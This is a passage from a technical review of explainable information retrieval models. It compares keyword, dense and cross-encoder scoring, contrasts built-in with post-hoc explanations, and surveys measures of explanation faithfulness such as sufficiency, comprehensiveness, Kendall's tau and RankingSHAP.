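# Intrinsically explainable retrieval models: explanations inside the relevance score or added afterwards

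## How search models score documents and where explanations enter

An intrinsically explainable retrieval model is a search model that computes its relevance score from the same parts it shows as the explanation of that score. Most search models sort documents by a score they don't explain, so a user who wants to know where the score came from needs a separate procedure to reconstruct an explanation afterwards. The difference matters most to people who must judge a result on its merits, such as a programmer choosing code to reuse or a lawyer searching for a similar case.

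Either kind of model takes a query and returns a ranked list of the most relevant documents from a collection. The collection typically holds millions or billions of documents (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*), which can be web pages, emails or functions in a codebase. A scoring function computes a number from the query and a document, and that number determines the document's rank. How much anyone can explain about a ranking depends heavily on the kind of scoring function that produced it.

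### Keyword, dense and cross-encoder scoring

BM25, a formula that grew out of research in the 1970s and 1980s, scores a document by the query words it contains. For each of these words, it multiplies a rarity weight by a frequency weight, then adds up the products. The rarity weight is higher for words that are rarer in the whole collection, so a match on "dictionary" counts for more than a match on "the". The frequency weight rises with the number of times the word occurs in the document, with diminishing returns, and is lower if the document is longer than average. At a common setting, in a document of average length, the frequency weight is 1.0 for a word that occurs once and 1.375 for a word that occurs twice, and it never exceeds 2.2.

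Users can list the matching words, see what each one added to the score and check the total. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) write in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* that researchers generally regard BM25 as inherently explainable for this reason. The formula's weakness is that it matches only words, so a document that uses only the word "PC" scores nothing for the query "computer".

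Dense retrievers address this by comparing embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that represent texts. A neural network, usually a transformer such as BERT, encodes the query and each document separately, typically as vectors of 768 numbers. The score is the similarity of the two vectors, usually their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. The method is practical for large collections because the document vectors do not depend on the query, so the system can compute them in advance and look up the nearest ones when a query arrives.

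Like a BM25 score, a dot product is a sum, here of 768 products. Xu and colleagues relay Lin's observation that BM25 and dense retrieval are variants of one architecture, in which a simple similarity function compares separate vectors for the query and the document. But each position in BM25's vector stands for a word in the vocabulary, while the positions in a dense embedding have no labels. In practice users see only the total, and they would learn nothing from seeing all 768 products.

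A cross-encoder joins the query and the document into one sequence and runs the network over the pair, so every word of the query can affect how the network represents every word of the document. A final layer converts one of the resulting vectors into a score. *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022) reports results on the passage-ranking task of the TREC 2020 Deep Learning Track, a shared test for search systems. A BERT cross-encoder that reordered BM25's top 1,000 passages beat BM25 alone on each of three quality measures, by roughly 14 to 20 points out of 100. However, the network must run in full for every pair of query and document. The user again receives one number, and this time there are no separate query and document vectors behind it to compare.

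Because scoring every document with a slow model would take too much computation, large systems almost always work in stages. A fast method such as BM25 or a dense retriever picks out hundreds or thousands of candidates, and a slower model reranks only those. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) divided the field into transformers that rerank and dense retrievers that rank directly. Staged ranking is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, describes cross-encoder rerankers as perhaps the most successful design of their kind in production, and in its sample code BM25 fetches 100 candidates and the cross-encoder keeps the best 10. A staged system has two scoring functions, so explaining the reranker's scores cannot show a user why a document is missing if the first stage dropped it.

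Researchers often compare rankings by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average over all queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i}$$

If the first correct result is at rank 1 for one query, rank 2 for another and rank 5 for a third, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.57. MRR gives the top positions much more weight, since moving a correct result from rank 2 to rank 1 adds as much as moving it from outside the results to rank 2. An MRR of 0.5 can mean either that the correct result always comes second, or that it comes first for half the queries and never appears for the rest. MRR also doesn't measure why a model ranked a document where it did, so a model that puts the right document first on irrelevant grounds still gets the full score.

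### One query and two snippets

A small case from code search makes the problem concrete. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *XSearch*, use a query that asks for a merge of two dictionaries in which the new values overwrite existing keys. A dictionary in Python is a table that assigns a value to each key. One candidate, snippet A, merges the dictionaries but leaves existing keys alone. Snippet B merges them and overwrites. Reduced to essentials, A could look like this:

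```
for key, value in extra.items():
    if key not in base:
        base[key] = value
```

And B like this:

```
for key, value in extra.items():
    base[key] = value
```

Suppose the base dictionary assigns 1 to "x" and 2 to "y", and the extra one assigns 3 to "y" and 4 to "z". Both snippets add "z", but A leaves "y" at 2, while B changes it to 3, the correct result for the query. A raises no error, so a programmer who picks it could miss the outdated value.

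For these two versions, BM25 would rank the wrong snippet, A, first. After the system strips plurals, the only word they share with the query "merge two dictionaries and overwrite existing keys" is "key". It occurs three times in A and twice in B, and BM25's penalty for A's greater length is too small to cancel the difference. The user could see exactly why A ranked first and that the reason is a poor one, so a transparent score does not guarantee a good ranking.

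A good dense retriever or cross-encoder might well rank B first, with a score of, say, 0.84 against 0.81 for A. But a user can't tell from these scores that A lacks one of the two requirements, or which one. The 0.03 gap could just as well come from variable names or length. Liu and colleagues describe this as the normal situation for developers who use code search. They get a similarity score but no indication of which part of the code satisfies which part of the query.

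### Explaining after the score or before it

An explanation can enter in two places. In what Liu and colleagues call "predict-then-explain", a trained model scores A and B, and then a separate procedure produces a post-hoc explanation. That procedure might highlight the words that mattered most, or fit a simple model that imitates the complex one. The ranking does not depend on the explanation, so deleting or replacing it would leave the scores at 0.84 and 0.81.

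The reverse order is "explain-then-predict". In the running example, a model of this kind would first split the query into two requirements, "merge two dictionaries" and "overwrite existing keys". It would then find the line of code that best matches each requirement and compute a score from the strength of those matches. Suppose the matches are 0.9 and 0.3 for A, and 0.9 and 0.8 for B. If the score is their average, A gets 0.60 and B gets 0.85, and the user can trace A's lower score to the second requirement. The explanation is built in because the model computes the score from its parts. XSearch is a model of this type, and ColBERT is a related, older model that adds up matches between individual words.

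Post-hoc methods work on existing models, including the strongest ones, but they do not guarantee that the explanation matches the model's computation.

### The case for interpretable models

The best-known argument against relying on post-hoc explanations comes from outside search. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) holds that courts, hospitals and other institutions making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly. She argues that an explanation reproducing everything the original model computes would be equivalent to that model and make it unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, users don't know which 10% it gets wrong.

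An imitation model can also predict the original's outputs well while relying on different inputs, so agreement on outputs does not show that the two work the same way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses only age and criminal history could produce the same pattern.

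This argument applies most directly to explanations that are themselves models. Highlighted words are not meant to reproduce the whole computation, and Rudin instead objects that they leave out too much. She shows an image classifier for which the highlighted regions look essentially the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". Highlights on snippet A could similarly mark the line `if key not in base` as important without indicating whether it counted for or against the snippet.

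Rudin also rejects the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors as input. She expects such cases because, where the data allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, at least one is probably simple enough to understand. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the recommendation and distinguishes high-stakes decisions from the low-stakes uses, such as online advertising, for which the field mainly developed.

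The usual reply to Rudin's recommendation is that it is hard to follow in search. Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022) cite it in their survey, *Explainable Information Retrieval*, but observe that it is challenging to build a fully transparent model that still performs competitively, especially among complex neural models. Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from structured data, in which each column already means something to a person, whereas a search engine starts from raw text. She grants that interpretable models can take considerable computation and expertise to build, but points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes and are nearly as accurate as the networks they derive from.

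BM25's lower accuracy than the BERT cross-encoder is weak evidence that interpretability reduces accuracy. Rudin warns against comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and blaming the difference on interpretability. Comparing a decades-old keyword formula with BERT risks the same mistake. A fair test would compare BERT with a modern model designed to be interpretable.

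### Partly interpretable models and a disputed division

In their survey *Explainable Information Retrieval*, Anand and colleagues found that most rankers that their designers call "interpretable by design" are only partly interpretable. Some combine their matches in a way people can follow, but the network that produces the embeddings is opaque. Others restrict the input to a few selected sentences, which users can read, but users cannot inspect how the model selects or scores them. Of the five rankers the survey lists as explainable by architecture, four have only one explainable component. The exception is ILMART, a set of small decision trees that ranks documents by numerical features and does not process raw text. According to a 2023 tutorial by Anand, Sen and colleagues, also titled *Explainable Information Retrieval*, designers leave some components opaque to keep performance competitive.

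In the running example, a concept-matching model gives the user only a partial explanation. It displays 0.3 next to A's second requirement, and that number enters the score, but the reason it is 0.3 remains hidden in the embeddings. A cruder encoder might have linked "overwrite existing keys" to the line `if key not in base` with a strength of 0.8, since that line is about existing keys, even though it protects them from being overwritten.

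Some researchers question the division itself. In the 2024 workshop paper *On the Application of a Common Theoretical Explainability Framework in Information Retrieval*, Albarelli, Lucchese and colleagues call the split between interpretable-by-design and post-hoc explainable models "not well defined and sometimes misleading". They argue that every model is explainable to some degree. In their view, an explanation consists of evidence taken from the model and an interpretation of it, and the interpretation is trivial in models that others call intrinsically interpretable. They suggest grading the evidence by how much of the model it covers. For attention weights, which record how strongly a transformer links each word to the others, they count about 14 million relevant parameters out of BERT's 109 million, or 13%, and judge that too little for a faithful explanation. Saha and colleagues also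 consider it debatable which models are "inherently explainable". They cite an argument that even k-means, a simple method for sorting data into groups, can count as opaque because the boundaries between groups depend on combinations of features.

The objection is right that how well people understand a model is a matter of degree, although the share of parameters they understand is only a rough measure, since a small component can decide the output. But there is usually a definite answer to whether the displayed parts of an explanation enter the score. The word weights of BM25 do, while highlights that another procedure computes after the ranking do not. The terms "built-in" and "post-hoc" refer here only to this distinction, and a built-in explanation may cover a large or a small part of the model.

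Papers use the word "intrinsic" in two senses. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, apply it to any method that derives an explanation from a model's internal state. They therefore class Integrated Gradients as intrinsic. That method traces how the score changes as the input moves from a neutral baseline to the actual text, and assigns each word a share of the change. It needs access to the model's internals, but it runs on a finished model and doesn't affect the ranking. Anand and colleagues class gradient methods as post-hoc, and so does *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (2025), which calls methods with access to a model's parameters "model-introspective". Liu and colleagues reserve "intrinsic" for explanations that are used in the retrieval decision. This report also classes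 gradient methods as post-hoc, even though they use the model's internals.

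## What makes an explanation of a ranking faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what determined the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two. A highlighted line of code can look like the right reason for a high score even though the model relied on variable names. A faithful explanation of a bad ranking will look wrong, such as that BM25 puts snippet A first because it contains "key" three times.

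An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The risk is high when a second model trained on human-written explanations writes the explanation, because its training rewards text that resembles the human ones, whether or not it matches the first model's computation.

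Jacovi and Goldberg reject three common tests of faithfulness. People's ratings don't work, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model. Human labels of the correct evidence show what the model should have used, so they don't help when the model is wrong. An explanation can also improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

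Jacovi and Goldberg say built-in explanations need the same tests of faithfulness as any others. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify, and point out that researchers considered attention weights inherently interpretable before later work cast doubt on them. They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

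### A score, a preference or a whole list

A classifier makes one decision about each input, but a ranking contains many. Anand and colleagues distinguish pointwise explanations, which cover one document's score, from pairwise explanations of why one document ranks above another and listwise explanations of the entire order. These explanations can differ for the same ranking. In the dictionary example, the requirement "merge two dictionaries" contributes a lot to both snippets' scores, but it adds the same amount to each, so it doesn't explain why B ranks above A.

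*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) shows this with an artificial hiring model. The model adds up a candidate's skills, experience and grades, then multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate doesn't meet the minimum requirements. Meeting the requirements matters more to a candidate's score than anything else, but in a list where everyone meets them, they cannot affect the order.

The researchers first applied SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its input features, to the individual scores. It still gave the requirements a high value. Their own method, RankingSHAP, hides the same features for all candidates at once, ranks the candidates again and measures how much the order changes. It gave the requirements a value close to zero. SHAP's result can be faithful to the scores and RankingSHAP's to the order, so anyone testing faithfulness has to specify which of these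 the explanation is about.

### Keeping and removing the evidence

Two widely used measures, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text classifiers, test an explanation of a single score. Let $s(q,d)$ be the score of document $d$ for query $q$, and let $E$ be the part of the document that the explanation presents as evidence. The measures compare the full score with the score of the evidence alone, and with the score of the document without it:

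$$\text{sufficiency gap} = s(q,d) - s(q,E)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(q,d) - s(q,d\setminus E)$$

A good explanation has a small sufficiency gap and high comprehensiveness. Suppose the full document scores 0.90, the evidence alone scores 0.85, and the document without the evidence scores 0.30. The sufficiency gap is 0.05, so the evidence alone nearly produces the full score. Comprehensiveness is 0.60, so the score depends heavily on the evidence.

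An explanation can do well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness when a document repeats itself. Suppose a document scores 0.90 and contains two passages that make the same point, either of which scores 0.88 alone. An explanation that selects just one of them includes enough evidence, so its sufficiency gap is only 0.02. But it omits the other passage, which keeps the score at 0.88 when the selected one is deleted, so comprehensiveness is also only 0.02.

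If the evidence were the whole document, the sufficiency gap would be zero, so evaluators limit the amount of evidence. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages each measure over evidence sets that make up 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text.

Comprehensiveness can also be negative, if the evidence counted against the document. For example, deleting the line `if key not in base:` from snippet A turns it into snippet B, apart from some extra indentation. The dense retriever's score would then rise from 0.81 to about 0.84, so comprehensiveness would be −0.03. An evaluator who looked only for large positive values would dismiss the line that makes A wrong.

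### Comparing orders

For whole lists, researchers usually measure agreement with Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of documents, subtracts the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, and divides by the total:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The orders ABCD and ACBD differ only in the pair B and C, so five of the six pairs agree and tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Unlike MRR, tau gives no extra weight to the top of the list, so swapping the first two documents lowers it as much as swapping the last two.

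Singh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models*, use tau to extend the two evidence tests to rankings. Their explanations are small sets of numerical features, such as a document's BM25 score. If $\pi$ is the original order, $\pi_E$ the order the model produces from the selected features alone, and $\pi_{\setminus E}$ the order it produces without them, then:

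$$\text{validity} = \tau(\pi_E, \pi) \qquad \text{completeness} = -\tau(\pi_{\setminus E}, \pi)$$

Validity corresponds to sufficiency and should be close to 1. Completeness corresponds to comprehensiveness, but values near 1 are unrealistic because only a reversed order would give 1. Removing all the useful features should leave an order unrelated to the original, which gives a completeness of about 0.

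Researchers also use tau to measure the fidelity of a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, by comparing the surrogate's ranking with the original model's. A high tau is weak evidence that the surrogate explains the model, because two models can produce the same ranking for different reasons, as in Rudin's COMPAS example. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that fidelity tests rest on the assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way.

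Singh and Anand (2018), in *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling*, report a case in which this assumption failed. They explained a ranker that adds ten terms to each query before scoring, so they knew which terms it used. Their surrogate was a simpler ranker with its own added terms. When they fitted it to the top ten documents, it reproduced their order with a tau of 0.96, but only 13% of its terms were among those the ranker had used. Fitting it to 2,500 document pairs from across the ranking, instead of the 45 pairs in the top ten, raised the share of correct terms to 58% but lowered tau for the top ten to 0.50.

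### Contributions that add up to the score

An explanation is additive if its contributions sum to the score, sometimes after adding a constant that is the same for every document:

$$s(q,d) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

BM25's word weights have this property, and so do the averages in the concept-matching example. There, A's score of 0.60 is 0.45 from the first requirement plus 0.15 from the second, and B's score of 0.85 is 0.45 plus 0.40. Additive explanations can be subtracted from each other, so explaining two scores also explains the preference between them. B leads by 0.25, all from the second requirement.

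*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) shows that additivity guarantees consistency, meaning that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. This holds because equal contributions have equal sums. SHAP is additive and therefore perfectly consistent, but gradients are not unless the explanation also includes the missing constant.

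But additivity only constrains the total. Someone could split B's 0.85 into 0.60 and 0.25, and the sum would still be right. A measure called infidelity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as standard, checks the individual contributions by comparing the changes they predict with actual changes in the score. For tests that remove a set of parts $S$, it is the average squared error:

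$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\left(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i - \big(s(x)-s(x\setminus S)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

Removing B's second match lowers its score by 0.40. The true split predicts this exactly, while the false one predicts 0.25, a squared error of 0.0225. Infidelity depends on which removals the evaluator tries, so a value of zero on single removals is weak evidence of how the score changes when two parts are removed together.

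### Agreement with reference explanations

Researchers can also compare an explanation with a reference. If $T$ is the set of terms in the explanation and $G$ the set in the reference, the usual measures are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T\cap G|}{|G|}$$

These numbers measure different things depending on where the reference comes from. Anand and colleagues note that references people write without regard to the model can only test plausibility. A reference from a transparent ranker, whose reasons are known, tests faithfulness. Singh and Anand measured the 13% precision in their experiment against a reference of this kind. But a method may recover the reasons of a simple ranker and still fail on a neural one, so they have to assume that success on the first carries over to the second.

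A third option is to use another method's explanations as the reference, which one study of neural rankers did. Agreement between two post-hoc methods could mean that both are right or that both make the same mistake. Of the twelve post-hoc approaches to explaining rankings in Anand and colleagues' overview, six relied on references of some kind, and only four were evaluated for faithfulness or for sufficiency and completeness.

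### Deleting text creates unfamiliar inputs

Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity require scoring altered documents, which can be unlike anything in the training data. For example, deleting `base[key] = value` from snippet B leaves a loop without a body, which is invalid Python. A model trained on working code might give the altered snippet a low score because the evidence is missing or because the input is unfamiliar.

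Hase and colleagues give a clearer example. Suppose researchers train BERT to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then explain a prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. The model never saw the mask during this training, so its output for the mask depends largely on its random starting weights and other settings. The explanation subtracts that output from the original one, so it partly reflects chance. Hase and colleagues accept that the replacement caused the change in output, but they object that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data.

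Their remedy is to add a copy of every training example with most of its words removed at random, so that the model also trains on incomplete texts. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text classification datasets, but it changed the measures much more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness of explanations from a random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Because the two models were trained differently, the drop does not isolate the effect of strange inputs, but it shows that comprehensiveness scores from ordinary models need caution.

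*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole language model. The model learns throughout training to fill in masked words, so it treats a mask as "no information at this position". Anyone explaining a finished search model cannot retrain it, so they have to choose the least disruptive way of deleting text. Hase and colleagues found that using the mask token or blocking the model's attention to a word usually did less damage than removing the word or replacing its embedding with zeros. Singh and Anand replaced deleted words with a word outside the vocabulary, because many rankers are sensitive to document length.

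### Criteria that disagree

Even with perfectly familiar inputs, the measures can contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each rank two explanations of the same output in the opposite order from either of the others. Their case is a model with four input features and a full score of 20. One explanation presents features 2 and 3 as the evidence, and another presents features 3 and 4:

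| Evidence | Score of evidence alone | Score without evidence | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation is more faithful by sufficiency and the second by comprehensiveness. A third explanation gives the four features contributions of 12, 3, 2 and 1, which are the drops in score from removing each feature on its own. Its infidelity on single removals is therefore zero, the best possible. Yet its top two features, 1 and 2, do worse than either pair in the table on both of the other measures, with a sufficiency gap of 19 and a comprehensiveness of 14. The measures conflict because the score depends on combinations of features. Removing feature 1 from the full set lowers the score by 12 points, but features 1 and 2 together, without the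 other two, score only 1.

This case is constructed, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not how often. There is also some evidence from practice. Shanklin and colleagues cite reliability tests by Tomsett and colleagues, which found that measures of image highlights did not all capture the same notion of fidelity, and a more pessimistic study, which concluded that some measures are too unreliable for real use.

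Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone decides what the explanation should mean. A highlighted passage could mean that the passage is enough to produce the score, which calls for a sufficiency test, or that the score depends on the passage, which calls for a comprehensiveness test. Their main example is the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. Suppose two factors raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while two others add 3 and 2.5 independently. A method that divides joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice that lists two reasons omits both, even though correcting either one would lower the score by 4, more than correcting any other factor.

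The same applies to search. A lawyer who will read only the displayed passage needs it to be sufficient. A developer checking whether a ranker depends on copyright notices needs to know what happens to the ranking without them. Neither can rely on a "faithfulness score" without knowing which test produced it.

Even a chosen measure may not show which explanation is right. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares three attribution methods on neural networks that plan vehicle routes. The methods highlighted different families of features, but disturbing the input that each method rated most important changed the network's decision at rates within 0.02 of each other.

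### Aligned explanations

All of these measures test an explanation from the outside. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, instead define a requirement on how the model computes its output. They call an explanation aligned if the model computes its prediction $\hat{y}$ from the attributions themselves:

$$\hat{y} = g(\hat{\pi}(x), z)$$

Here $\hat{\pi}(x)$ is the attributions that the model produces for input $x$, $z$ is the features that people can interpret, and $g$ is a simple rule such as a weighted sum. The definition requires that the attributions come from the model itself, that they lead directly to the prediction through a simple operation, and that the features be fully interpretable. This sense of "aligned" is unrelated to matching parts of a query to parts of a document.

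BM25 meets all three criteria. A dense retriever fails the third because the 768 positions in its vectors have no meaning to a person, even though the dot product is a simple rule. SHAP values for a finished cross-encoder fail the first. Gradients meet the first because they come from the model, but they fail the second because the model does not use them to compute its prediction.

The definition guarantees that anyone can recompute the prediction from the displayed attributions and features, and that changing an attribution changes the prediction in a known way. It does not restrict how the model arrives at the attributions. For example, a concept-matching model could score snippet A as a whole at 0.60 and then assign a match of 0.60 to both requirements. The matches still average 0.60, so the explanation is aligned, but it hides that A satisfies the first requirement and fails the second.

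Lobet and Chiaromonte observed a similar failure in practice. They trained networks to detect whether an image of simple shapes contained a triangle, using a design that adds up attributions for individual pixels. One version, which had a crude final stage for producing the attributions, classified the images accurately, but its attributions located the triangles at close to chance level. The network had computed the answer early and passed it on through the attributions. Only triangles determine the correct label, so an accurate network must have used them, and an explanation that misses them does not show where the answer came from. Versions whose final stage preserved the spatial layout located the triangles much better.

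For this reason, Lobet and Chiaromonte treat alignment as one of four criteria. An explanation should also pick out relevant signals, stay stable when irrelevant context is removed, and be sufficient to recover the prediction. When an expert's annotations define which signals are relevant, picking them out comes close to plausibility. Stability and sufficiency need separate tests even in an aligned model. When the researchers fed only the highlighted parts of images back into their networks, accuracy fell, but much less in versions trained to give the same explanation for those parts as for the full image.

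## Explanations computed after the ranking

Methods that explain a finished ranker differ in how much access to it they need. Some need only the order of its results, some need its scores for edited documents, and gradient methods need its internal weights. A method that needs less access works on more rankers, including commercial ones that outsiders can only query, but it has to infer more about how the ranker works.

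One of the simplest methods deletes a single word from a document, scores the document again and takes the drop in score as the word's importance. According to a survey by Anand and colleagues, Qiao and colleagues did this with a BERT ranker and found that its scores depended on only a few words per document, often words that also appeared in the query. But deleting words one at a time underrates words that can substitute for each other. If a document contains both "overwrite" and "replace", deleting either one may barely change the score because the other remains.

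### Surrogates for a single score

LIME, a method originally for explaining classifiers, deals with this by deleting many combinations of words. It makes copies of the document with randomly chosen words missing, scores each copy with the original model, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from the words that remain. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{d'} w(d')\left(s(q,d')-\beta_0-\sum_i\beta_i z_i(d')\right)^2$$

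where $z_i(d')$ is 1 if the copy $d'$ still contains word $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w(d')$ gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The explanation consists of the fitted weights $\beta_i$.

Suppose a document scores 0.84. Deleting either "overwrite" or "replace" lowers the score to 0.82, and deleting both lowers it to 0.50. If all four versions count equally, the fitted model gives each word a weight of 0.17. If the fit excludes the version that lacks both words, because it differs most from the original, each weight falls to 0.02. The ranker is the same in both cases, so the explanation depends partly on how the method samples and weights the versions.

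Two early systems adapted LIME to search. EXS, also by Singh and Anand, treats the top results as "relevant" and everything below them as "irrelevant", then converts the ranker's scores into probabilities of these two classes. Its explanations therefore describe what gets a document into, say, the top ten. LIRME, by Verma and Ganguly, skips the conversion and fits the surrogate directly to the scores. They got better explanations by replacing words chosen at random or by distinctiveness than by replacing words chosen by position.

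There was little early evidence that these explanations were faithful. According to Anand and colleagues, the EXS paper tested neither the explanations nor how well the surrogates fitted the ranker. The LIRME paper compared its terms with terms from documents that people had judged relevant, which tests only plausibility. In a later user study, people found EXS about as complete and transparent as ExDocS, which reranks documents using interpretable features, but they rated ExDocS as more interpretable. However, ExDocS lowered ranking quality, which EXS cannot do because it does not change the ranker.

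In *ir_explain*, Saha, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) present a software library of such methods and use it to check the stability of EXS. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", they took the passage that a neural reranker had placed first and made small edits that kept its meaning, such as changing "several persons" to "multiple persons". Only three of the ten explanation terms stayed the same, and the word "important" went from raising the score to lowering it. EXS gave "sanuk", a Thai word for having fun, a negative weight in both versions, although the passage is about sanuk.

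The negative weight could be faithful, since the ranker might handle a rare foreign word badly. The change between two nearly identical passages is more worrying, although the edits may have changed the ranker's own output. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that one example doesn't prove that EXS is unstable in general.

### Surrogates for whole rankings

A surrogate can also be trained to imitate a ranker on all queries at once. Singh and Anand (2018), in *Posthoc Interpretability of Learning to Rank Models using Secondary Training Data*, trained two rankers on 5,000 web queries, using 132 numerical features of each query and document. They then used these rankers to order the results of other queries, turned the positions into labels (the top five results got the highest label, the next five the next highest, and so on), and trained tree-based surrogates on the labels.

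When the surrogates could use all the features, their agreement with the original rankers reached a Kendall's tau of 0.87. With only 24 features that the researchers considered readable, such as whether the query words occur in the document, tau never exceeded 0.46 for the whole list or 0.34 for the top ten. Training on 15,000 queries instead of a few hundred did not solve the problem. For one ranker, the readable surrogate still put almost as many relevant documents in the top ten as the original, so two rankers can be about equally good but order documents quite differently.

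Anand and colleagues conclude from these results that a readable surrogate can be faithful for some queries but not all. A search system could measure tau for each query and show the surrogate's explanation only where agreement is high, but it would then have no explanation for the other queries.

Intent modelling narrows the task to one query. Singh and Anand look for a few extra query terms that make a simple keyword ranker reproduce the complex ranker's order. They start from the 1,000 most distinctive terms in the retrieved documents. For each term and each pair of documents, they compute how much more the term adds to the score of the document that the complex ranker placed higher. A set of terms explains a pair if the terms' differences for that pair add up to more than zero.

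For example, suppose the original order is A, B, C. The term "chemical" adds 2 points more to A than to B, but 1 point less to B than to C. The term "safety" adds 1 point less to A than to B, but 2 points more to B than to C. Each term alone explains only one of the two neighbouring pairs, but together they explain both, with a difference of 1 point for each pair. Because terms interact in this way, finding the best set is computationally hard (NP-hard), so the method repeatedly adds the term that explains the most additional pairs.

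This procedure needs only the order of the results. If the ranker's scores are available too, it can add or remove each candidate term in real documents and discard those that don't change the score. In tests on DESM, a neural ranker that compares word embeddings, this check raised the share of correct terms from 32% to 55%. But the surrogate's order for the top ten agreed only weakly with DESM's (tau of 0.19). Fitting the surrogate to the top ten alone raised tau to 0.41 but lowered the share of correct terms to 41%, the same trade-off Singh and Anand found with simpler rankers.

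Singh and Anand also applied the method to DRMM, a neural ranker they had trained on a news collection. For the query "afghanistan flag", the explanation terms for DRMM included "US" and "official", while those for DESM included "flagpole" and "banner". For "electoral college 2008 results", the terms for DRMM included "gore", a candidate from 2000. Singh and Anand attribute this to bias from old news articles. That is plausible, but they had no reference terms for DRMM, so it remains a hypothesis for a developer to test.

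Later methods of this kind have had similar problems. Saha and colleagues repeated an evaluation of two of them, BFS and Greedy, on five neural rankers. They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list. For BFS they got values of 0.38 to 0.42, compared with 0.49 to 0.52 in the original report. For Greedy, four of the five values were lower than originally reported and one was higher. Saha and colleagues suggest randomness in the methods as a possible cause.

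In another example, they ran four explainers on the same neural ranker for the query "causes of stroke?", and report that all four approximated its ranking well. BFS produced "causes", "stroke", "high" and "arteri" (a shortened form of "artery"), while Greedy's ten terms included "uncommon", "vast", "list" and "well". No term appeared in all four explanations. Saha and colleagues object that terms like Greedy's don't help users. Their objection is about plausibility, but the lack of overlap is also a problem for faithfulness, because it means that many different explanations can approximate the same ranking well.

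The same thing can happen when the explanation for ranking one document above another consists of general rules. The *ir_explain* library can list which retrieval axioms, or formal rules of good ranking, favour one document over another. For the query "exons definition biology", it compared a document in which the query words were on average 281 words apart with one in which they were 2,960 words apart. An axiom about closeness favours the first document. But the second contains the query words 102 times in total, compared with 31 in the first, so a rule that rewards frequency would favour it. One of the two rules fits whichever document a ranker places higher, so the fit doesn't show that the ranker uses that rule.

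### Shapley values for lists

RankingSHAP, the method from the hiring example, does not fit a separate ranker. It hides a feature by giving it the same value in every document. If only the features in a set $S$ stay visible, $v(S)$ is the agreement between the new order and the original one, usually Kendall's tau. The importance of feature $i$ is its Shapley value, the average increase in agreement when it joins a set of other features:

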